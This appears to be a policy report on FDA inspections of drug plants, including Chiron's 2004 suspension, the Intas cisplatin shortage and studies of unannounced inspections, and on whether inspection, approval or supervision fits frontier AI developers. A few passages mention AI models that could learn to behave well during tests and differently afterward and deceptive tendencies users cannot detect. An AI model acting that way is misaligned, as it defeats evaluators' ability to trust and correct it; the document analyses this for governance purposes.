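On August 25, 2004, Chiron reported that routine tests had found bacteria in lots amounting to about 4.5 million doses. It quarantined its entire supply for the season and began an investigation. The company believed it had found the cause and that only those lots were contaminated. It retested all the others, and they tested negative. On September 28, a Chiron official assured a US Senate committee that the vaccine would arrive.

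British inspectors began a three-day inspection of the plant that day. On October 5, five days after they finished, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency immediately suspended Chiron's flu vaccine licence for three months. In a statement carried by Semiconductor Digest, the regulator cited breaches of GMP and concern about possible microbial contamination. Chiron could not release any Liverpool flu vaccine to any country, but it could continue making other products there, including yellow fever vaccine.

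The FDA learned of the suspension only after it had taken effect. The head of the British agency said he had lacked the legal authority to tell the Americans sooner. An FDA team left for the UK the next day and inspected the plant from October 10 to 15. The team found significant deficiencies in quality control, and the FDA concluded that it could not adequately assure the sterility of the remaining lots, even though their retests were negative.

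The US would therefore probably have lost the vaccine even if the British regulator had left the licence in place, provided the FDA had inspected the plant before the doses shipped. But the FDA's chronology mentions no plan to inspect Liverpool until the agency heard of the suspension. Replacing the doses that season was impossible because flu vaccine takes more than six months to prepare. In August, US officials had decided to buy several million extra doses from another manufacturer, Aventis Pasteur, as a precaution.

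Chiron restarted in stages. According to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Chiron anticipates start of manufacturing facility remediation*, the plan was for British inspectors to clear some areas of the plant for use while repairs continued in others. The British regulator lifted the suspension in March 2005, about five months after imposing it. The FDA inspected in July and found the company's proposed corrections "generally acceptable". BioWorld reported that Chiron then expected to supply 18 to 26 million doses for the next season, about half what it had promised the year before.

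### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

Intas Pharmaceuticals, which received the 2023 warning letter, made inexpensive cancer drugs at a plant near Ahmedabad, in western India. Three FDA inspectors arrived on November 22, 2022, and found hundreds of trash bags full of shredded documents in a garbage truck, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. In the warning letter, the FDA described some of what they learned over the next ten days. One analyst had poured acetic acid into a trash bin holding slips from a laboratory balance. The FDA also wrote that an analyst had weighed the same samples of amitriptyline, an antidepressant, several times and admitted that he had not reported all the results.

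The inspectors also distrusted the plant's checks for microbes. An analyst reviewing samples linked to a batch of the cancer drug carboplatin had counted two merged colonies as one, although the written procedure required counting them separately. A laboratory instrument later identified them as two different species. Intas had recorded no results above its limits in its cleanest areas for almost three years. The FDA had found similar faults at the plant in 2019, and the company had promised to correct them.

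Intas stopped production after the inspection. *Accord resumes making cancer drug cisplatin*, in Becker's Hospital Review, attributes the halt to the FDA, but KFF Health News and *Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children's Oncology Group Institutions*, a survey of children's cancer centers, describe it as voluntary. The dates suggest it was voluntary, because the FDA did not impose its import alert until June 1, 2023, six months after the inspection ended. The FDA issued its warning letter on July 28.

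The plant had supplied more than half of the generic cisplatin and carboplatin used in the United States. Doctors use these two drugs to treat as many as 500,000 new cancer cases a year. Intas also had a third of the US market for injectable methotrexate, another cancer drug. Premier, which negotiates drug purchases for more than 4,400 hospitals, realized in December that the halt endangered supplies, but did not immediately raise the alarm, partly because it feared hospitals would hoard. The FDA announced the cisplatin shortage on February 10, 2023. It later explained that it lists a drug as in shortage only after confirming that supply is not meeting demand.

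By June, 70% of the academic cancer centers in one survey were short of cisplatin and 93% were short of carboplatin. Doctors generally gave priority to patients they could hope to cure. For one week in May, a practice in Virginia gave some patients with uterine cancer 60% of the best dose of carboplatin, then raised it to 80% when a small shipment arrived. The price of a 600-milligram bottle on the unofficial market rose from the usual $30 to $345.

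Other manufacturers could not quickly fill the gap. Cisplatin cost as little as $6 a dose, so few companies had much reason to keep spare capacity. These drugs also need sterile production lines, which a company cannot expand or change without FDA approval. In 2020, Congress had given the FDA power to require companies to plan for shortages, but the agency had not yet issued the guidance needed to enforce that requirement. According to a Premier executive, no cisplatin maker had a response plan when Intas stopped production.

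To ease the shortage, the FDA allowed imports of cisplatin made in China for which it had not approved a US application, a step it generally takes only after considering other options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It also worked with five manufacturers to increase capacity and helped another return to the market, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA's Efforts Result in Cisplatin Supply Exceeding Demand* (2024).

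But the day after placing Intas's plant under an import alert, the FDA (2023) also exempted 25 of its drugs, including cisplatin, carboplatin and amitriptyline, because they were medically necessary and a ban might cause or worsen a shortage. An independent reviewer had to certify every batch after examining its manufacturing records, test results and electronic data. For batches already made, an independent laboratory had to run each test three times. Citeline's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* compared the conditions to those of a consent decree.

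Intas, by contrast, could release new batches before they were certified. The reviewer had up to 45 days after release to finish the work, so a patient could receive a drug before anybody outside the company had certified it.

Intas resumed making cisplatin about a year after the inspection. The FDA declared the national shortage over on June 27, 2024, more than 16 months after announcing it. The plant was still under the import ban in November 2025, but cisplatin and carboplatin were among the drugs still exempt, according to ProPublica's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*.

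### Why regulators let banned plants keep supplying

The exemptions for Intas followed a practice that began at least ten years earlier. By 2010, more than 200 critical medicines were in short supply in the United States. Low profits were one cause, but FDA enforcement had worsened the shortages by leading some manufacturers to shut production lines temporarily. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the agency's drug center, moved its small shortage team up the hierarchy to report to her deputy. From then on, when compliance staff wanted to penalize a plant, the shortage staff advised on how the penalty would affect supply.

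Consent decrees can contain similar exceptions. In a decree covering a plant in Morton Grove, Illinois, the Department of Justice (2022) defined a drug as medically necessary if it treats, prevents or diagnoses a disease and patients have no other adequate source or substitute. A judge approves those exceptions, and they appear in a public court file. Exemptions from import bans received much less scrutiny.

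In 2025, ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that since 2013 the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 foreign factories, most of them in India. Reporters had to reconstruct the list from archived copies of import alerts because the agency had never kept a comprehensive one. Congress had required the FDA since 2012 to report annually on how it relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the agency first mentioned these exemptions in a footnote in 2024.

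Three FDA inspectors arrived unannounced at a Sun Pharma plant in Halol in 2022 and found what appeared to be metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near sterile areas. The FDA banned the plant's products but exempted more than a dozen. It returned without notice in June 2025 and again found problems with sterile manufacturing, including for some drugs that were still exempt, according to a person familiar with the visit.

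Woodcock defended the exemptions as "a practical approach". Without them, she said, the FDA might have had to rely temporarily on drugs from a manufacturer it knew nothing about. Another former official thought harm was very unlikely because the exempted drugs underwent extra tests and outsiders checked the results. Former and current inspectors replied that these safeguards still depended on companies that the FDA had banned partly for unreliable or deceptive testing.

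The available evidence does not show how much harm the exemptions did. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. Such reports do not show that the drug caused the harm, and the FDA also received complaints about some of the same drugs made by other manufacturers. The agency could have learned more by routinely testing the exempted drugs or looking for patterns in the complaints, but it did neither. Woodcock said testing was expensive, though she conceded that regular checks "would have enhanced our confidence".

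Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's aging committee, asked the FDA for a full list of exempted drugs after the report. They later proposed that the agency alert hospitals and other large buyers when it grants an exemption, ProPublica reported. In May 2026, the committee announced that the country's largest drug distributors had confirmed buying exempted drugs (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Press Nation's Largest Pharmaceutical Distributors*). Three months later, Gillibrand and Scott (2026) were still asking the FDA what it had done since the cisplatin shortage to prepare for the next one.

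## Do unannounced inspections find more, and do they make firms safer?

An inspection can halt a plant and leave cancer patients short of cisplatin, so it matters what inspections achieve. People who favor surprise visits often claim that inspectors who arrive without notice find more faults, that companies behave better when they expect inspectors, and that fewer people are harmed as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, because inspectors could find many more faults without any company changing its behavior, and a company could correct many faults in its paperwork without making its drugs any safer.

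### Does surprise reveal more faults?

The most vivid evidence comes from India, where in January 2014 the FDA began giving drug plants one business day's notice or less. The journalist Eban (2019) describes the first of these visits, which was planned for a Monday at a Ranbaxy plant. The official arranging it feared a leak, so he booked flights outside the FDA's travel system and moved the visit to Sunday morning. In the laboratory, the two inspectors found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and test records in preparation for Monday. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. At another plant, inspectors found perfect records of microbial tests on samples that did not exist.

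According to Eban, the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious classification, official action indicated, rose by almost 60% under the program. But this is a comparison over time, and other things changed besides the lack of notice. Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to seven felonies a few months earlier, which gave inspectors good reason to look harder. The FDA also stopped letting companies arrange its inspectors' travel, which had come with golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. The scene in the Ranbaxy laboratory is better evidence than the percentage because it proves that some plants used the notice period to forge records, though it doesn't show how many did.

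The FDA dropped the initiative in 2015, after 19 months of surprise visits. *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes the decision partly to the lack of a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating the initiative.

The FDA planned its second attempt more carefully. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the pilot that began in March 2022 is meant to compare about 250 inspections in India and China at 72 hours' notice or less with about 250 at eight weeks' notice or more. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 of these inspections, 110 of them unannounced. In October 2025 *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, by FDA official Sweeney (2025), put the pilot at about 61% complete, with the evaluation still in progress, and listed staffing, logistics and cost as the obstacles. By March 2026 the figure was about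 62%, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026). If both percentages refer to the planned 500 inspections, the agency had completed only about five more in over four months. It did make more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

Even a finished pilot may not settle the question, because the FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to have only one. Unless the announced visits in the pilot also have two, the comparison will mix the effect of surprise with that of a second inspector.

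The pilot is also fairly small. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections ended in official action. Suppose the rate for announced visits is the same, and the rate for unannounced visits is 60% higher, or about 21%. With 250 visits in each group, a standard significance test would detect that difference only about two times in three. It would usually miss an effect half that size.

The best randomized evidence comes from hospitals, where surprise made no detectable difference to how much non-compliance surveyors found. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced accreditation surveys and 11 to announced ones. The surveyors made about 16,000 usable assessments against 113 indicators of good practice. Non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, with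 a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher, which makes a big increase in findings unlikely.

Both results could be right, because notice helps an organization only if it has faults that it wants to hide and can hide in time. A worker can backdate a cleaning record in an evening, but a hospital cannot easily change in a few weeks how its wards run. A public hospital may also have less reason to deceive a surveyor than a drug exporter that could lose its American sales. If so, surprise matters most where inspectors rely on records that staff can quickly rewrite, but neither the Indian program nor the Danish trial tested this.

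### How the choice of plants distorts the figures

The FDA publishes how often its inspections end in each classification, but these rates are an unreliable way to judge its methods because they depend heavily on which plants the inspectors visit. In fiscal year 2021, 30% of drug inspections ended in official action, up from 13% in fiscal year 2019, even though the number of such results fell from roughly 217 to 110, based on GAO's totals. During the pandemic, the FDA had postponed most routine visits but kept many for-cause inspections, where it already suspected trouble.

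A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 10% of routine visits and 50% of for-cause visits end in official action. If for-cause visits make up 7.5% of the total, the overall rate is 13%. If they make up half, it is 30%, even though the plants and inspectors are no different. Since inspectors often make for-cause visits without notice, a simple comparison of announced and unannounced inspections could credit surprise for finding faults that a tip-off had already pointed to.

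Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. From fiscal years 2018 to 2020, inspectors found faults in 66% of 2,286 foreign inspections and 64% of 1,812 domestic ones, and about 11% of each group ended in official action. China and India had higher rates than the United States. By fiscal year 2025 the order had reversed, with 21.6% of inspections ending in official action in the United States, 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Neither set of figures shows whether surprise works, because the FDA chooses plants according to risk and its choices change from year to year. American plants seldom get notice, so the newer figures are consistent with surprise working and the older ones with it making no difference. The gap between foreign and domestic plants that the agency reported in May 2025 does not resolve the conflict,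 because it was not specific to drugs.

The classifications also reflect decisions made after the inspection. GAO found that the FDA reclassified about 40% of the foreign inspections its staff had recommended for official action between fiscal years 2018 and 2020. Reviewers can downgrade a case if the evidence is too weak or the company has made or promised adequate corrections. Pharma Manufacturing reported that in June 2024 senior members of the House of Representatives complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in the foreign program. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, a study of food-safety inspections, found that an inspector's schedule can also affect the results.

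### Do companies behave better when they expect inspectors?

Drug plants that the FDA inspected for the first time were more likely to have serious faults, according to Citeline's *Warning Letters Mount As FDA Completes Initial Inspections Of Under-The-Radar Facilities*. This is consistent with the idea that inspection makes companies follow the rules, but plants that had escaped attention for years may also have been worse for other reasons, such as less experience with American rules.

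In the basic theory of deterrence, a company saves money by cutting corners but risks a larger loss if inspectors find out. Its expected loss in a year is *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of an inspection, *q* is the chance that inspectors detect the fault, and *L* is what detection would cost the company. If *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.3 and *L* is $20 million, the expected loss is $1.2 million, so a manager who cares only about money will cut any corner that saves more than that. Doubling either *p* or *q* doubles the expected loss. Unannounced inspections are meant to raise *q*. "You can't have the month of January as your good manufacturing month," Altaf Lal, who started the 2014 program in India, told Eban. He wanted companies to comply all the time, not just during inspections.

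Two experiments on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat tested different parts of this calculation. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. That group's compliance improved only slightly.

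The likely reason was poor targeting, since the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. Using a statistical model of the regulator's decisions, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections it targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Any inspectorate therefore faces a trade-off, because random visits give the least biased evidence of how an industry behaves, but targeted visits seem to do more to improve it.

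*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports the same team's earlier experiment, which changed the quality of the checking. Gujarat required many plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected some of 473 plants, assigned each an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.

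Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, the source of the fee or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect. But the two results together suggest that more visits achieve little unless the inspectors go to the right places and report what they find.

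### Do better inspection results mean less harm?

A fault recorded by an inspector matters to patients only if it makes a dangerous product more likely. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested a version of that link for medical devices, using seven years of data and a sample of 4,767 inspections. They used a Cox model to estimate how different conditions raised or lowered the rate of product recalls over time.

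Inspection results predicted later recalls, but they became unreliable as the same investigator returned to a plant. The rate of recalls also rose by 21% at an investigator's second inspection of a plant and by 57% after the third, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017) that this increase occurred regardless of the inspection result.

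The study's great advantage is that it judges inspections by recalls rather than by violation counts. A falling count could mean that the plant has improved or that the inspector has grown lax, whereas recalls are "hard to manipulate", Ball said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. His co-author Siemsen suggested that managers who get to know an investigator may let their standards slip, which supports the FDA's advice to send someone new after several clean inspections.

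That explanation is plausible but unproven. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may have sent some of them back to plants that already had problems. The estimate for later visits also rests on only 285 inspections in which an investigator was visiting a site for at least the third time. Even if inspection results predict recalls, that doesn't show that inspections prevent them, because a badly run plant will tend to have poor inspections and many recalls even if the inspections change nothing.

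Workplace safety provides the strongest evidence that inspections themselves prevent harm. California's safety regulator chose some employers in hazardous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than they would otherwise have had. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close.

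The California study compares inspection with no inspection, so it does not measure whether surprise adds to the benefit. It may also miss some deterrence, because the uninspected employers knew they could be inspected too. If that threat made them more careful, the total effect of the inspection program was larger than 9.4%.

The pandemic might have served as a natural experiment for drugs, but when the FDA stopped visiting plants, it also stopped collecting much of the evidence that would have shown whether they were getting worse. Foreign drug inspections were still 79% below their earlier rate at the end of 2022, according to *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reported the researchers' warning that deferring visits "may have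 consequences", but the data they used were the inspections and their results.

### How many plants the FDA reaches

Deterrence also depends on how often inspectors come, and for drug plants that is not very often.

| Fiscal year | Inspections in the US | Inspections abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 750 |
| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 365 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 763 |
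| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 |
| 2024 (no pre-approval visits) | 432 | 540 | 972 |
| 2025 (no pre-approval visits) | 702 | 546 | 1,248 |

The figures up to 2023 come from GAO and include pre-approval inspections. The last two rows come from the FDA and exclude them, so they understate the recovery. Nearly all of the 2025 increase was in the United States.

At the end of fiscal year 2025, the FDA's catalog contained 5,953 manufacturing sites. There was one inspection for every four or five sites, counting 61 inspections by trusted foreign regulators. The site total includes 1,704 makers of medical gases, which the FDA had left out of earlier reports, so it is not comparable with older totals.

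The pandemic left a backlog that has been slow to clear. The FDA treats a visit as mandatory if it has never inspected a plant or has not done so for five years. Such plants made up 30% of the routine inspections it planned for fiscal year 2020 and more than 80% of those for 2022, which left little room for the other plants it considered most dangerous. Eglovitch and Mezher cited a September 2024 Associated Press report that the agency was still trying to catch up on about 2,000 drug plants. Sweeney said in March 2026 that the FDA had not managed to make routine visits every two years because it was concentrating on the riskiest sites. She told manufacturers that there was "less predictability about when we will come".

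The FDA has struggled to keep inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 drug investigators and lost as many. Officials blamed travel, pay, workload, poor training and the strain on family life. By June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in the China office were empty. About a third of the inspectors lacked the experience to work abroad on their own, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025).

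In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced plans to cut about 3,500 full-time FDA posts, nearly 18% of the agency's 2024 workforce. The department had not published the details by December, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*. The number of drug inspectors seems to have been more stable than the agency's total staffing. Sweeney counted 210 in October 2025, close to the number of US-based posts that GAO's figures imply were filled in June 2024. By March 2026 there were just over 200, and the FDA hoped to add about 45 within about a year.

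The staff cuts did more visible damage to food inspections. According to *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025), inspections of foreign food plants fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed the loss of staff. Drug inspections rose in fiscal 2025, but half the fiscal year had passed before the April layoffs. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

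### A few companies and rare disasters

Researchers could measure the effect of inspections in California because hundreds of workplaces had enough injuries to count. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the harms that worry regulators most are catastrophes that may never have happened before.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten developers, that each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that inspection would halve that risk. The chance of seeing no catastrophe over five years would be 0.98^50, or 36%, without inspection and 0.99^50, or 61%, with it. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that inspection worked, and one catastrophe would be only weak evidence that it had failed. To distinguish a 2% risk from a 1% risk by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 developer-years with inspection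 and another 2,300 without, which would take ten developers 460 years.

Researchers would also lack a good comparison group. A government would probably inspect every major developer, and any it left out would soon hear what inspectors had asked the others. Comparing the years before and after inspections began would not help much, because the models and the companies' safety methods would have changed in the meantime.

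There are so few frontier AI developers that officials could visit all of them every year, avoiding the FDA's problem of having too many plants to inspect that often. Deterrence would then depend mainly on whether inspectors could detect faults that a developer wanted to hide. But the same inspectors would keep returning to the same offices, and the device inspections stopped predicting recalls when inspectors made repeat visits. Rotating staff would help less with only a few developers to rotate them among.

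Officials could still count lesser failures, such as skipped tests, altered records or safeguards that did not work. If they chose at random which inspections to announce, they might learn whether unannounced ones find more of these failures. They would have to judge, largely from engineering knowledge and past near misses, which failures make a catastrophe more likely. Ball and colleagues could check the same kind of judgment about medical devices against years of recalls, but AI regulators would have no such record.

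## Do the reasons for inspecting drug makers apply to AI developers?

Officials would have to inspect AI developers for a very long time before anyone could measure whether inspections prevented catastrophes. Until then, the case for inspection rests largely on an analogy with medicines, which has five premises: buyers cannot judge whether the product is safe, tests of the finished product miss some failures, the company knows more than the government, commercial pressure favors early release, and the harm can be severe. According to this argument, if all five hold for AI, officials should be able to examine how a developer works as well as what it sells.

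### Approval, inspection and supervision

People who call for "an FDA for AI" usually mean the agency's approval of new drugs, which is separate from GMP. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. They list factory inspection among the FDA's other activities.

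A GMP inspector checks what a company does against written rules and the company's own records. Supervision, which comes from banking, gives officials more freedom. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organization GovAI, defines it as broad power to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff and assess new products before launch, and they can require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

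| | Approving a product | Inspecting a process | Supervising a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | Whether the evidence shows that this product is safe enough | Whether the company follows the rules and keeps honest records | Whether the company's activities as a whole are too risky |
| When they do it | Before sale | At intervals, sometimes without notice | Continuously |
| What they can do | Refuse permission | Record faults and start enforcement | Advise, demand changes or delay a launch |
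| Familiar example | New drug applications | GMP inspections | Bank supervision |

Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. An official with approval power would ask whether the results show the model is safe enough to release. An inspector would ask whether staff ran the tests the company's procedures require, used the version it plans to release, and reported every result. A supervisor could ask all these questions and then press the company to delay the release, even if it had broken no rule. Only the inspector's questions fit the GMP approach, and officials can answer them without deciding how safe the model is.

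### Do the five premises hold?

In 1916, US government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment and found mostly mineral oil. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares frontier AI to that era. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI customers can check whether a model's code runs and whether its answers are useful. But they can't easily see whether it would deceive them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such tendencies arise during training and that users have little ability to detect them.

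Better-informed buyers would not solve the problem anyway. A contaminated drug harms the patient who takes it, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) argues more generally that large-scale risks fall on the whole population while developers and users take most of the rewards. The premise about buyers is therefore at least as strong for AI as for medicines.

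The premise about testing needs more adjustment. A laboratory can miss contaminated vials because it tests only a sample of them, whereas every copy of a model's weights is identical. But people use the model in different ways, and evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible requests, tools and settings. They also tend to look for problems they already have in mind and not for others, just as the makers of valsartan did not look for NDMA. Carpenter and Ezell make this criticism of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws. They compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

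Laboratory results can also be a poor guide to performance in use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Training could also teach a frontier model to behave well during tests and differently afterward, a danger that doesn't arise with drugs because a tablet's composition doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

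So product tests are not enough for AI, but inspecting the process would not necessarily fill the gap. At a drug plant, records of the sterilizer's temperature are better evidence of sterility than a test on 20 vials, because scientists know what heat does to microbes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which training methods reliably produce a safe model. An inspector could find out whether a developer had run its tests properly, but could not identify problems the tests weren't designed to detect.

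It is easier to show that developers know more than governments. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop note that ChatGPT's release caught governments off guard. Wills adds that a company may know about a new capability, or be using a model internally, long before it tells the public. Carpenter and Ezell report that bank regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter, and that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. They found nothing similar for frontier AI.

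But developers don't know the answers to some of the most important questions either. Inspectors can obtain test results that a company has kept to itself, but only if someone has run the tests. Officials would also need to avoid treating every alarming test result as a violation, because that would give developers a reason not to investigate their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulating only models with known dangerous properties would create the same incentive.

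As an example of commercial pressure, Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed up tests to meet a launch date. Drug companies also want to sell quickly, but they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with their regulator. Their newest products are usually the most profitable, partly because of patents, so even a successful company depends on the FDA's next approval. This gave Intas reason to take the agency seriously when it warned that it might withhold approvals. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with technology companies, which can often treat fines as a routine expense. A government that copied GMP inspections without any control over releases would leave out much of what makes drug companies cooperate.

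The remaining premise concerns the severity of the harm. After interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature, Stein and Dunlop concluded that the most capable models may pose risks as severe as those of the FDA's highest-risk medical devices. They thought these risks could also spread much more widely, because so many other products depend on the same few models, but they described the modeling of the risks as "poor or non-existent". Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign such probabilities to the dangers of AI. They warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible, but also against adopting the most restrictive rule whenever somebody imagines a horrific outcome. The premise holds despite this uncertainty because it requires only that severe harm is possible,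 but it gives little help in deciding how much inspection is worth paying for.

### Should officials approve each model?

Stein and Dunlop want governments to go beyond inspection. They credit the FDA's success with medical devices to five features working together: closer scrutiny of riskier and newer products, contact with developers throughout the process, wide access to information, a burden of proof that falls on the developer, and a balance between safety and innovation. Access to information includes the ability to inspect a company's data, processes and systems at will.

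For AI, Stein and Dunlop propose an "approval gate" that a developer must pass before putting a general-purpose model on the market, with third-party audits and strong powers of investigation. A gate works best once officials can identify a risk but before it can spread. They accept that there is no agreed standard yet for passing such a gate, so they would begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency, then tighten the requirements as the regulator learned. They acknowledge that the cost of compliance could favor large companies and that officials might rely too heavily on the industry's own experts.

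Salvador proposes a more detailed scheme, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training, partly because thieves could steal the finished weights before any release. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use.

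Salvador notes that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Type certification is not the only reason for this safety record, because the aviation agency also certifies the factories. Salvador also concedes that an AI developer might report false data, secretly use an unapproved model inside the company, or release a different model from the one the regulator approved. Officials could uncover these problems by inspecting the company's records and systems. Even a government that chose approval would therefore need something like GMP inspection to make it work.

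Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about approval. They argue that it works for drugs because a molecule is clearly defined, regulators know which companies are developing new ones, and trials produce large samples in which researchers can measure known harms. Anyone with access to an AI model's weights can modify it, so it is hard to say exactly what the regulator has approved. Differences between models also make it harder to pool evidence about them. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to complete the tests they promise. Of 85 follow-up studies promised for drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed 26 five years later.

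Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and lighter forms of regulation could create the missing conditions, so they do not regard their argument as an "impossibility result". They point out that in 1906 Congress let officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, decades before it required approval of new ones. This is a good precedent for starting with limited powers, but a weaker one for starting with GMP, because Congress granted the power to inspect drug factories in 1938, in the same law that required review of new drugs before sale, and made GMP enforceable only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that learning gradually is dangerous, because the first catastrophe might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

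Other critics object to approval on principle. After Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks and OpenAI had delayed another model, reportedly at the White House's request, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same objection to requiring developers to prove a model safe. It also argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech looks like prior restraint (government control of speech before publication), which the US Constitution largely forbids. Both objections are weaker against inspections, because inspectors need not certify that anything is safe. Both would apply again if an official ordered a company to stop a release, because that order would also need a clear standard.

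### Should they supervise the company instead?

Wills would ban training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless the developer accepted supervision. At first, officials would mostly collect reports, ask questions and share good safety practices among companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be outdated and that many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so a government needs to be able to watch closely now and act quickly later.

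This discretion creates risks. Officials might use it arbitrarily, or go easy on companies that could later hire them at much higher salaries. Developers might not know how to comply, and the confidential information that supervisors held would attract hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that governments should supervise only where no other form of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify these risks. Wills thinks frontier AI meets that test. GMP inspectors have much less freedom than bank supervisors, since they work from published rules and cannot close a plant themselves. These limits protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but inspecting against published rules works only if somebody can write good ones.

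Ball and Ramakrishnan focus instead on whom the rules should cover. They would regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research, for example more than $1 billion a year, rather than models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. One reason is that the computing power used to train a model has become a less reliable guide to what it can do. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it had learned to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that September.

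Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from the company rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for instance if one is good at acting independently and the other can explain how to make a pathogen. If the law required disclosure for every new model, officials would have to decide how much a developer could change an old model before it counted as new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company would report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, and also whenever it made a decision that could greatly increase the risk.

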